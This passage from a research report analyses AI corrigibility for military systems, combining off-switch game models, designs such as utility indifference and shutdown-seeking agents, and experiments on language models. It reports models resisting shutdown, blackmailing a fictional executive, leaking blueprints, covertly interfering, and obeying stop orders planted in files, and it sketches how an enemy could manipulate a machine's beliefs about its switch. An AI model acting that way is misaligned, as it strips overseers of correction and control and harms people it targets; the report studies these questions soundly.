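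A human who knows *U* and chooses rationally will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero.

Suppose *U* is +10 with a chance of 0.8 and −20 with a chance of 0.2. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

while deferring is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot leaves its off switch working because the human knows something useful, so it needs no separate rule telling it to obey.

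The result depends on the human's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also contrast a human's press with a lightning strike, which is unrelated to whether the plan was good. If lightning would stop the robot half the time, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth only 2 in the numerical example, so the robot should act at once.

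Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants will defer more readily but also choose worse plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the robot has more options.

### An enemy at the switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't include an enemy in their model. This report extends it by assuming that an enemy controls the switch with probability *q* and always presses it, and that otherwise the operator controls it and chooses rationally. Deferring is then worth (1 − *q*) × E[max(U, 0)], which is 8(1 − *q*) in the example. Acting is still worth 4, so the machine should defer only while *q* is below 0.5.

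Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same threshold. If the plan is bad, someone always presses the switch. If it is good, only the enemy does. After a press, the chance that the plan was good is

0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2).

When *q* is 0.1, the chance that carrying on would gain 10 points rather than lose 20 is about 29 per cent. Carrying on would lose about 11 points on average, so the machine should stop. When *q* is 0.5, the chance is two-thirds and the expected gain and loss cancel out, so the press no longer gives the machine a reason to stop.

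A better-informed enemy could do more damage by stopping good plans and letting bad ones run. It would have to know which plans were good and be able to block the operator's press. Deferring would then be worth

(1 − q) × 8 − q × 4 = 8 − 12q

which is more than 4 only while *q* is below one-third.

These thresholds fall quickly as the machine becomes more confident in its plan. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only their probabilities change.

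| Chance that the plan is good | Defer to a switch the enemy would always press if *q* is below | Defer to a switch the enemy would use to reverse the operator's choice if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A machine that is 99 per cent sure of its plan would therefore ignore the switch if it saw even a 3 per cent chance that the enemy controlled it. Greater possible harm makes the machine more willing to defer. If the bad outcome in the first row were −40 instead of −20, the machine should defer at any *q* below 1, even if the enemy always presses.

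If the machine's beliefs are accurate, its operator would want it to follow these thresholds. But an enemy can try to change what the machine believes. Suppose a missile battery is firing at its own side's aircraft and the enemy wants it to continue. The enemy can achieve this without touching the switch by planting a convincing report that someone has stolen the shutdown codes. Once the battery's estimate of *q* rises from 0.05 to 0.6, it will ignore genuine orders, and it may also distrust any reassurance that arrives over the same link. Authentication can lower *q*, but only if the machine believes that the authentication still works.

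Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine has other ways to find out whether its plan is good, it might disable its switch, gather the information and decide for itself. A drone that suspects a forged order could ask a second headquarters while continuing its attack. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point and adds researcher Ryan Carey's objection that a machine with mistaken prior beliefs about a person's rationality or values may still refuse correction. A mistaken estimate of *q* could also lead it to refuse.

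### Published games with bad or badly informed pressers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a theorem about human error that partly covers a hostile presser. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, deferring can't be its best choice when the human, on average, becomes more likely to press as the plan gets better. They had an irrational human in mind, but the theorem also applies to an enemy who tends to stop good plans.

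*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models a situation closer to war, in which an agent defends something, such as a computer network, against an attacker. The defender can choose one of two moves itself or ask a human, who has seen the attacker's move and picks the better reply with probability *p*.

If *p* is 1, the defender has reason to ask whenever it is uncertain about the relevant payoffs. If *p* is one-half, the human chooses at random, so asking is never better than acting alone. If *p* is 0, the human is in effect an enemy operator who understands the situation but always gives the worst advice, so the defender never has reason to ask.

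This agrees with the extension above for an enemy who reverses the operator's choices, where *p* is 1 − *q*. The threshold for *q* in that case is at most one-half, and it equals one-half only when the plan's expected gains and losses are equal.

But the attacker in this model doesn't know that the defender has an adviser, so it never tries to impersonate or silence one. Dable-Heath and colleagues also expect defenders to become less willing to ask for advice as the number of attackers and possible moves grows, because the human's advice is then less informative.

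A machine may have reason to bypass its operator even when no enemy is present. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this for a rational human and a machine that want the same thing but have different information. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

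| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is worth 7/4, so the best machine for this human sometimes acts without asking her.

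A drone and its headquarters can be in a similar position, since the drone may see the target clearly while only headquarters knows about a ceasefire. Garber and colleagues show that if the machine can tell the human everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This is not guaranteed when the link is limited, and they construct cases in which allowing the machine one more possible message changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. Giving the human more information can also make the machine defer less. An enemy could therefore change whether a drone defers by partly jamming its link, without forging an order.

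### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent whose obedience doesn't depend on the quality of the human's decisions. It has five separate values, in order of priority: waiting for the human's decision, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to wait.

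Nayebi proves that this agent waits even if the human often makes mistakes. The same reasoning applies if the human is an enemy, since the score for waiting doesn't depend on who responds. In the earlier example with *q* at 0.9, deferring is worth only 0.8 to the operator, compared with 4 for acting, but Nayebi's agent still defers. An enemy gains nothing by discrediting the operator, but can stop the machine every time if it seizes the switch.

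Nayebi also proves that the design benefits the human on average if two conditions hold: the human is vigilant, meaning they always press the switch when stopping is better, and the expected value of immediate shutdown isn't negative. An enemy who always presses meets the first condition, so the machine is then guaranteed only to be no worse than one that is switched off. For a missile battery during an air raid, being off may be disastrous, which would break the second condition.

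The design gives the agent a reason not to damage its switch, but whether it has a reason to repair a broken one is less clear. In the single-decision version, the agent loses points for any change in the expected chance that the switch works. It would lose as many points for a repair that raised that chance as for damage that lowered it by the same amount, so a drone might leave a broken antenna alone.

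These values also cannot protect the agent if an enemy rewrites them. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay corrigible after a hack, for much the same reason that no program can perfectly check whether other programs are harmful. Checking is feasible over a limited number of steps, which would suit a drone on a short mission better than a system that runs for years.

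### Making the machine indifferent

Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues studied, changes the utility a machine gets when its off switch is pressed. In Holtman's version, the machine receives a bonus when someone presses the button, equal to the utility it expected if nobody pressed minus the utility it expects after the press. For the minefield drone, the bonus is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which raises the value of stopping from 0.2 to 0.9, the same as staying on. The drone then has no reason to put any effort into avoiding the order.

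Holtman tested the idea on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After people press a button to end petrol production, it loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. Without the bonus, the agent diverted some production into lobbying for a later press, and with enough influence it postponed the press for the whole simulation. With the bonus, it built petrol cars until people pressed the button at the usual time, and then switched to electric ones.

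The bonus also removes the machine's reason to prepare for a press. In another simulation, the agent could have given up one car to save its ability to build electric cars from destruction. It didn't, because it planned as if nobody would ever press the button. An indifferent drone might similarly fail to save enough fuel to fly home after a recall.

Holtman's remedy is to penalize the agent heavily for losing the ability to do a minimum of useful work after someone presses the switch. With the penalty, the agent gave up the car. Holtman proposes a sixth condition for corrigibility, that an agent should maintain the sensors and equipment it needs to shut down properly. The penalty also stopped the agent from building a second petrol-car line that nobody could stop. It wouldn't have prevented an unstoppable line that made only engines, because the scoring counted complete cars. An army would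 face the same problem with a drone that could launch smaller drones.

An indifferent machine has no reason to keep its off switch if it gains something by removing the switch. In the simulations, the agent pressed or disabled its button when doing so raised production by as little as 1 per cent. Holtman warns that a clever attacker might create such an incentive. For example, if the enemy's missiles home in on radio signals, an indifferent drone could improve its chances by shutting down the radio that links it to its operator. Holtman recommends making the switch physically hard to disable, which may be difficult on a small drone.

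Holtman also simulated an attacker, called the Bribal Cat, that offers the agent free petrol cars if it gives up its indifference. The agent refused four cars but accepted six. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the agent's reward function, the attacker had to offer more than 5,000 cars, but the penalty made the agent easier to threaten. If the threatened attack on its reward function had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, it would lower the agent's expected score by 10 points, so the agent would hand over two petrol cars, worth 4 points, to prevent it.

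An indifferent machine doesn't treat a press as evidence, so a false report of stolen codes wouldn't make it distrust its operator. But it also won't resist an enemy who has really stolen them, so the operator has to rely entirely on the lock to tell friend from enemy. When the lock is good and a failed stop order would be disastrous, this seems safer than relying on the machine's judgement. If the enemy can easily break the lock, the machine's indifference makes it easier for the enemy to shut it down.

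### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes an agent with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a history of everything that happens until shutdown. A POST agent may prefer one ten-minute history to another, but it has no preference between a ten-minute history and an hour-long one. Thornley's theorem applies when an agent prefers the prospect in which the off switch stays unpressed to the one in which it is pressed, and POST is meant to remove that preference.

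According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained agents to behave this way in 2026 using a method called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agents moved around gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares, and collected coins before the game ended. An agent could make the game last longer by stepping on a particular square.

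Cullen and colleagues scored each agent on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality was highest when the agent made every possible game length equally likely. Usefulness compared the coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The agents trained with DReST came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and collects ten. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 5.5. It still gets the highest possible usefulness score, because it collects every available coin at each length. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

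Thorstad is right that working longer is often good. But an agent that would do anything reasonable to get the extra nine coins also has a reason to delay shutdown, and some of this loss may be unavoidable if that reason is removed. A more direct worry for an operator is that the neutral agent still extends the game half the time. This is good evidence that it has no preference for longer games, but it is still interfering with the switch.

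An enemy would find a POST agent fairly easy to stop. The agent doesn't care how long it runs, so it has little reason to use fuel to keep a saboteur away from the switch, or to repair the switch for its operator. An army could have soldiers or a separate system guard the switch, but a drone in flight has neither nearby.

Capture differs from shutdown because an enemy who reprograms a drone can leave it running for just as long. POST allows the drone to prefer serving its operator over serving the enemy when it would run equally long either way, so it could resist capture. But it could resist a new mission from its operator for the same reason. POST addresses only the shutdown part of corrigibility, and the rest requires other methods.

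### Wanting to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) builds on a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson and considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. This deliberately breaks the condition that an agent should have no incentive to press its own shutdown button. The AI also has a useful secondary goal, which it pursues if it can't shut itself down. Alternatively, its operators can promise to shut it down in return for good work.

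Conitzer would place the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is weak enough that any AI with worrying abilities could escape from it. Between the two is a simple button that shuts the AI down. An AI that became dangerously capable would therefore break out and press the button before it could escape from the outer sandbox. This is a kind of tripwire that the AI wants to set off, so it has no reason to hide its abilities.

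The AI's goal would need careful wording. An AI that wanted only to be off might blow up the world to make sure of it, or first build other AIs to check that it stayed off. If its goal were just to press the button, it might find a way to do so without shutting down. Conitzer suggests the goal could be to shut down by pressing the button, quickly and without affecting much else. Conitzer also worries that people might come to depend on the AI before it found a way to switch itself off.

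Of the designs discussed here, a shutdown-seeking machine has the strongest reason to keep its off switch working. It would resist jamming that blocked a stop order and repair a broken antenna. But it would also help an enemy who wanted to stop it. A drone whose goal allowed any form of shutdown might fly straight towards the nearest air-defence missile.

An enemy could also win the machine over by offering to shut it down sooner than the operator would. Suppose the operator has promised to shut the machine down after ten days of good work, and the enemy offers to shut it down tonight in exchange for the positions of the operator's troops. A machine that wants to stop as soon as possible would prefer the enemy's offer if it believed the enemy. The operator could offer an earlier shutdown, but would then lose the machine's help.

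In one of Conitzer's examples, an AI's designers set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, to catch the AI if it gains free access to the internet. An enemy who learned the address could switch the AI off from a phone. The designers could require a secret password, but the AI would have to know it too, so an enemy who captured a copy of the AI might be able to extract the password.

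Conitzer gives an informal proof that, under four assumptions, the plan would prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. Whatever dangerous abilities an AI might develop, it must be able to escape the inner sandbox well before it becomes dangerous. Developers must test an AI at that intermediate level before they build a stronger one. The AI must then press the button immediately, and people must stop building stronger AIs once it does. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and wonders whether people would just strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. If an air-defence system had just switched itself off during a raid, its commanders would have an urgent reason to do that.

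## What shutdown experiments on current models found

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, will let people shut them down. The models tested can usually run computer commands or send emails, so they can interfere with a shutdown as well as object to it. None of these models is a superintelligence, and nearly all the tests are simulations. The tests can still show whether a system with an unfinished task will interfere with an order to stop, and comparing versions of a test gives some evidence about why.

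### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They asked each model to solve a series of simple maths problems and to run a command whenever it needed the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would shut the machine down, so a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish the series. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further problems anyway.

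According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. An instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but in only 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

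The position of the instruction also mattered. Developers can put instructions in a system prompt, which normally takes priority over the user's messages. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt. Some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) gives a figure of about 90 per cent for Grok 4 even under the strengthened wording, which is hard to reconcile with Thorstad's 2 per cent unless the two figures refer to different positions of the instruction.

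In this experiment, the shutdown rule worked less well in the system prompt than in a user's message. An army would probably still want the rule in the system prompt, because an enemy may find it easier to imitate a user's message than to change the system prompt.

### Clearer instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment by the company's interpretability team, which used a stricter measure. The team counted a model as complying only if its next action after the shutdown notice was the command that triggered shutdown, so even an attempt to save its answers counted as a failure.

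Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84 per cent when it was told in advance to allow it. It complied every time when the team told it that shutdown outranked every other instruction and that it should keep running the command. The instruction to keep running the command mattered because some earlier failures occurred when the model stopped issuing commands altogether, apparently in a mistaken attempt to accept shutdown.

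With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, each complied in all 500 runs. All three models also complied when the team told them that the machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace them. No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. The team also tried the original experiment's instructions in its own set-up, where they worked less well than the new wording.

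A one-week project for BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, reproduced both results on o4-mini with 100 runs per condition. With the original instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs, against 23.4 per cent in the original study. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted. The project tested only one model, and 100 runs could easily miss a failure rate of 1 or 2 per cent.

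A clear ranking of instructions therefore works well in this environment, but someone has to write it before the conflict arises. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports the original researchers' reply that models in the real world will often face conflicting instructions. A commander who tells a drone to "hold this position at all costs" creates such a conflict without mentioning shutdown.

### A robot with a red button

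*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration by Palisade Research, which also ran the maths experiment. The group put a language model in control of a robot dog and told the model to patrol a room. The model could see through the robot's camera, and the room contained a large red button that, when pressed, would shut the robot down on its next action. Sometimes, when the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the software that carried out the shutdown.

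This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. With ten physical trials, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 60 per cent. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in simulation.

Patrolling a room is more like a military task than solving maths problems is. But the result depended on the design giving the model access to the shutdown software. If the button had cut power to the motors directly, the model's response would have made no difference.

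### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described tests of sixteen models from several developers. Each model managed email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, it was instructed to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was changing direction and would replace the model that day with one that had opposing goals. They also showed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair.

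Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs. In another version, Anthropic removed the models' goal and told them that their replacement had the same priorities but performed better.

| Model | Blackmail when the replacement had opposing goals (%) | Blackmail when the replacement had the same goals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
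| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |

Bostrom's argument implies that a model should have no instrumental reason to resist a better replacement with the same goal. GPT-4.1 behaved as this predicts, but Claude Opus 4 mostly did not. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the replacement, because Anthropic also changed the model's own instructions. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's priorities, while others asserted that self-preservation was critical. No model used blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

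Another scenario removed the threat to the model. The model worked for a military contractor whose new direction conflicted with its goal, and a company claiming to share that goal asked for confidential defence blueprints. All sixteen models leaked them, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent. This is closer to Bostrom's goal-content integrity than to self-preservation, because the models followed their original goal rather than the owner's new one. They had no specific evidence that the request was genuine, so an enemy who knew a system's goal might be able to obtain secrets by sending an email that claimed to share it.

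Anthropic built these scenarios to leave no obvious harmless way to protect the goal, and repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more often. It knew of no such behaviour in real use. But the rates may not overstate what models would do if they thought the situation was real. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was in a test. A model's stated conclusion may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this evidence is only suggestive.

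### Why Claude's behaviour changed

A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Training reduced it more. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace most of the problem to gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted mainly of conversations without tools. They think that when the model had to act by itself, it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

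Researchers first trained a model on examples of AIs behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 per cent to only 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well with far less data, even though these conversations were quite unlike the tests.

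The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on Anthropic's evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

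Researchers at two University of California campuses also tested Haiku 4.5, along with six other models, in an experiment described by Fortune (2026). Each model was given a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model, and all seven acted to protect that model, which a desire for their own survival can't easily explain.

### Three explanations

A model may resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. It may be confused about whether the instruction to finish outranks the instruction to stop. Or it may prefer to keep running even when that serves no other goal. The experiments only partly distinguish these explanations.

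| Change to the experiment | If the model is pursuing the task | If it is confused about ranking | If it prefers to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | It complies | It complies | It resists | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied |
| Shutdown clearly outranks the task | It may still resist | It complies | It may still resist | The same three models always complied |
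| The ranking is clear, but the model will be wiped and replaced | It has little extra reason to resist | It complies | It resists more | The same three models always complied |
| The replacement shares the model's goals | It resists less | No clear prediction | It still resists | GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, but Claude Opus 4 usually continued |

The first row is good evidence that these three models did not have a strong preference for staying on. Chin mentions a contrary result, in which models resisted shutdown more when the experimenters told them they would never run again. But a model that will never run again also can't finish its task later, so this result doesn't distinguish a survival preference from pursuit of the task.

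It is harder to tell whether a model resists shutdown because it is pursuing the task or because it is confused. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one critic argued that a model may follow Bostrom's reasoning and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. The clear ranking would then work like the minefield drone's penalty for disobedience, which outweighs the drone's reason to stay on but doesn't remove that reason. One of the researchers replied that, to resist shutdown, the models only needed to follow instructions and notice that shutdown would block this particular task. On this view, the results are not evidence of a general tendency to seek survival. A useful test would make the task more and more important while keeping the ranking equally clear. If resistance returned, confusion would be a poor explanation for it.

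If the models resisted shutdown to finish their task, that would support Bostrom's prediction most directly, since he expected survival to matter as a means. The support would still be modest, because developers had trained the models to finish tasks, and the models could read in the shutdown notice exactly what stood in the way. Chin reports the original researchers' suggestion that training on maths and coding may reward models for getting around obstacles. If the models were confused by their instructions, the results would support Bostrom much less, since a clearer order would fix the problem. If they preferred to keep running for its own sake, the results would go beyond his argument, because survival would then be a final goal.

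Some mixture of task pursuit and confusion seems the best explanation for the maths experiment. The blackmail results could more plausibly reflect a preference for continuing to run, although imitation of fiction could produce the same behaviour. An operator facing blackmail would have the same immediate problem in either case, but the success of Anthropic's training suggests that having a goal doesn't inevitably lead to this behaviour.

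Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the maths experiment. The task involved no significant harm, a single study of a single task can't support broad conclusions, clearer instructions removed resistance in other models, and most of the resistance that remained came from Grok 4. The last two are strong objections to treating resistance as a general property of capable models. Other experiments partly address the first two, since the robot trials used a different task and Anthropic's scenarios did involve harm. In Anthropic's most contrived scenario, seven of ten models usually cancelled an emergency alert despite information that the executive would die. None of this shows that a model would resist shutdown to continue a real catastrophe.

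### Results from late 2026

In a test published in October 2026, the most capable models nearly always stopped when asked. For *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents doing software work, cut each off at some point, inserted a stop request and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, using six wordings of the request and ten positions for each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

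Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, had the highest rate, 11.7 per cent on the second set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any of the three. Grok 4.6 did not exceed 0.4 per cent, although its predecessor had failed to comply most often in the maths experiment. The two tests are too different to measure the improvement.

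In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the order's signature and learned that it was genuine. In one case, Kimi K3 verified the order and then postponed shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. On the coding tasks, most models that failed to comply kept working without explicitly refusing, so an operator who looked only for refusals would have missed most failures.

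Biyani and colleagues also used another AI to classify the models' stated reasons. The most common reason on the second set of tasks was suspicion that the request was fake, at 38.6 per cent. In the developers' sessions, it was that the task came first, at 25.8 per cent. The classification had no category for wanting to keep running, so the AI would probably have put any such statement under "other".

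The researchers acknowledge that these tests measured how a model responded to a stop request but gave it no chance to prevent one. A model that would manipulate its operator into never sending one could therefore get a perfect score. The experimenters also blocked the models' commands, and a reply that accepted shutdown didn't prove that a running process would end.

Models still failed in other ways in 2026. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026) put models in a simulated AI laboratory and gave them reasons to object to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered covertly, though many intervened openly without permission. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates don't show how often they happen in ordinary use. They say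 an agent facing shutdown also interfered covertly.

An operator does not need a model's consent to stop it. Perez points out that a model's output takes effect only through the program that runs it, so people can stop the program by closing an account or cutting a connection. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and before OpenAI had identified them.

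### Stop orders from the wrong sender

A few tests have included an unauthorised party. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posing as an agent's owner opened a new private conversation and ordered the agent to shut down. The agent complied, though it had detected the same impostor in an earlier conversation. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents fail in this way.

In runs without any signature check, Biyani and colleagues hid an emergency order to stop, supposedly from a human overseer, in files and query results that the models read while working. Models were wrong to stop in these runs. The table compares these hidden orders with openly delivered requests on the second set of coding tasks.

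| Model | Failed to stop for open requests, all six wordings (%) | Failed to stop for the open overseer's order (%) | Stopped for the hidden overseer's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3 | 0 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7 | 0 | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1 | 0 | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7 | 0 | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0 | 4 | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5 | 18 | 0 of 32 |

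Biyani and colleagues conclude that without a way to check the source, agents trade one failure for the other. The first and last columns broadly support this, but one covers six wordings and the other covers only one. For the overseer's order alone, Fable 5 obeyed 96 per cent of the open requests and stopped for only one hidden request. It may have used where the order appeared as a clue to who sent it. That would help against an enemy who can plant text in a file, but not against one who has taken over the operator's channel.

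With the invented values used earlier for an air-defence battery, these rates would give an expected loss of 2.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.13 for Fable 5. If a failed stop were a hundred times as bad, Fable 5's expected loss would rise to 4.1 and Gemini's would stay at 2.4, so Gemini would be the better choice despite being gullible. But Gemini's zero rate of failed stops comes from only about 50 open requests, so its true rate might be several per cent.

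The signature check in the main experiment doesn't fill this gap. On both sets of coding tasks, every completed check confirmed that the order was genuine, so the models never had to reject an order with a bad signature. Some models rarely asked for a check. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in only 7 to 23 per cent of tests, depending on the tasks, while Fable 5 did so in 83 to 100 per cent. Both almost always stopped, but a signature does little to protect a model that stops without checking it.

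### An experiment with a military task

No published experiment appears to combine a military task with stop orders from both an operator and an enemy. Researchers could run one entirely in simulation, with a language model directing an unarmed drone that maps a minefield. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes software that could serve as a starting point. The software treats the model as an untrusted commander and has separate safeguards against harmful commands and unauthorised senders. A test version could record the model's attempted actions while preventing any interference from taking effect.

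The model would receive genuine signed orders, unsigned forgeries, old orders sent again, and orders signed with a key that headquarters had reported stolen. Its instructions in every run would state that a genuine order outranks the mission, so confusion about ranking would be a less likely explanation for resistance. The experimenters would vary how much would be lost by continuing and by stopping, and whether a replacement drone was ready. If the model resisted genuine orders less often when a replacement could finish the map, that would be evidence for Bostrom's instrumental reason.

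Some runs should give the model a choice before any order arrives, such as between two equally fast routes, one behind a ridge that blocks the radio. A model that chose the blocked route more often when it expected a recall would be avoiding the order in advance, which the 2026 software tests couldn't detect. For comparison, other runs would use a mission that was already complete, or a goal that shutdown wouldn't hinder.

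The experimenters should report obedience to genuine and forged orders separately, because a single score would hide the trade-off. They would also need many runs, since 3,000 genuine orders without a failure would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below about one in a thousand. Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, the scenarios should draw on recordings of real exercises. Biyani and colleagues found that AI judges were less likely to identify a shutdown test as a test when it came from a real developer's session than from a benchmark.

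## Which military systems meet the argument's premises

The models in the shutdown experiments could read a stop order, work out what it meant for their task and run commands that interfered with it. Many weapons can do none of this, including some that nobody can stop once they are in the air. Bostrom's argument gives a system a reason to stay on only if several things are true of it. He didn't set them out as a list, but his argument and the replies to it suggest five premises:

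1. The system has a goal that reaches into the future.
2. It represents its own shutdown, so its plans can take shutdown into account.
3. It has actions that affect whether shutdown happens.
4. Shutdown would lower its chance of reaching the goal.
5. It has no weightier goal of obeying its operator.

The list states some of the extra premises that Thorstad asks Bostrom's defenders to supply. A system that doesn't meet all five may still be hard to stop, but it won't have the reason to stay on that Bostrom describes.

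Perez argues that AI differs from ordinary engineered systems because it can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. But a system might also learn to avoid shutdown without understanding it. Perez cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on learning systems that people repeatedly interrupt. Such a system may learn to disable its stop button because it earned more reward when the button didn't work. This shutdown resistance would come from habit rather than the planning that Bostrom describes.

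As the minefield drone showed, a goal of obedience also has to be strong enough to outweigh the task. Perez cites a 2025 paper by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, who say that the penalty for evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than any reward the task offers.

### Four kinds of system

The table applies the list to four kinds of military system.

| | Loitering munition | Automatic air defence | Replanning swarm | Language-model agent |
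|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Harpy | Patriot | Perdix | Claude in Maven |
| Does its goal reach into the future? | Until it hits a target | While it is on duty | Until the flight ends | As long as the task lasts |
| Does it represent its own shutdown? | No | No | Perhaps as the loss of a member | It can reason about it in words |
| Can it affect whether shutdown happens? | No | No | Possibly, by where it flies | Depends on its tools |
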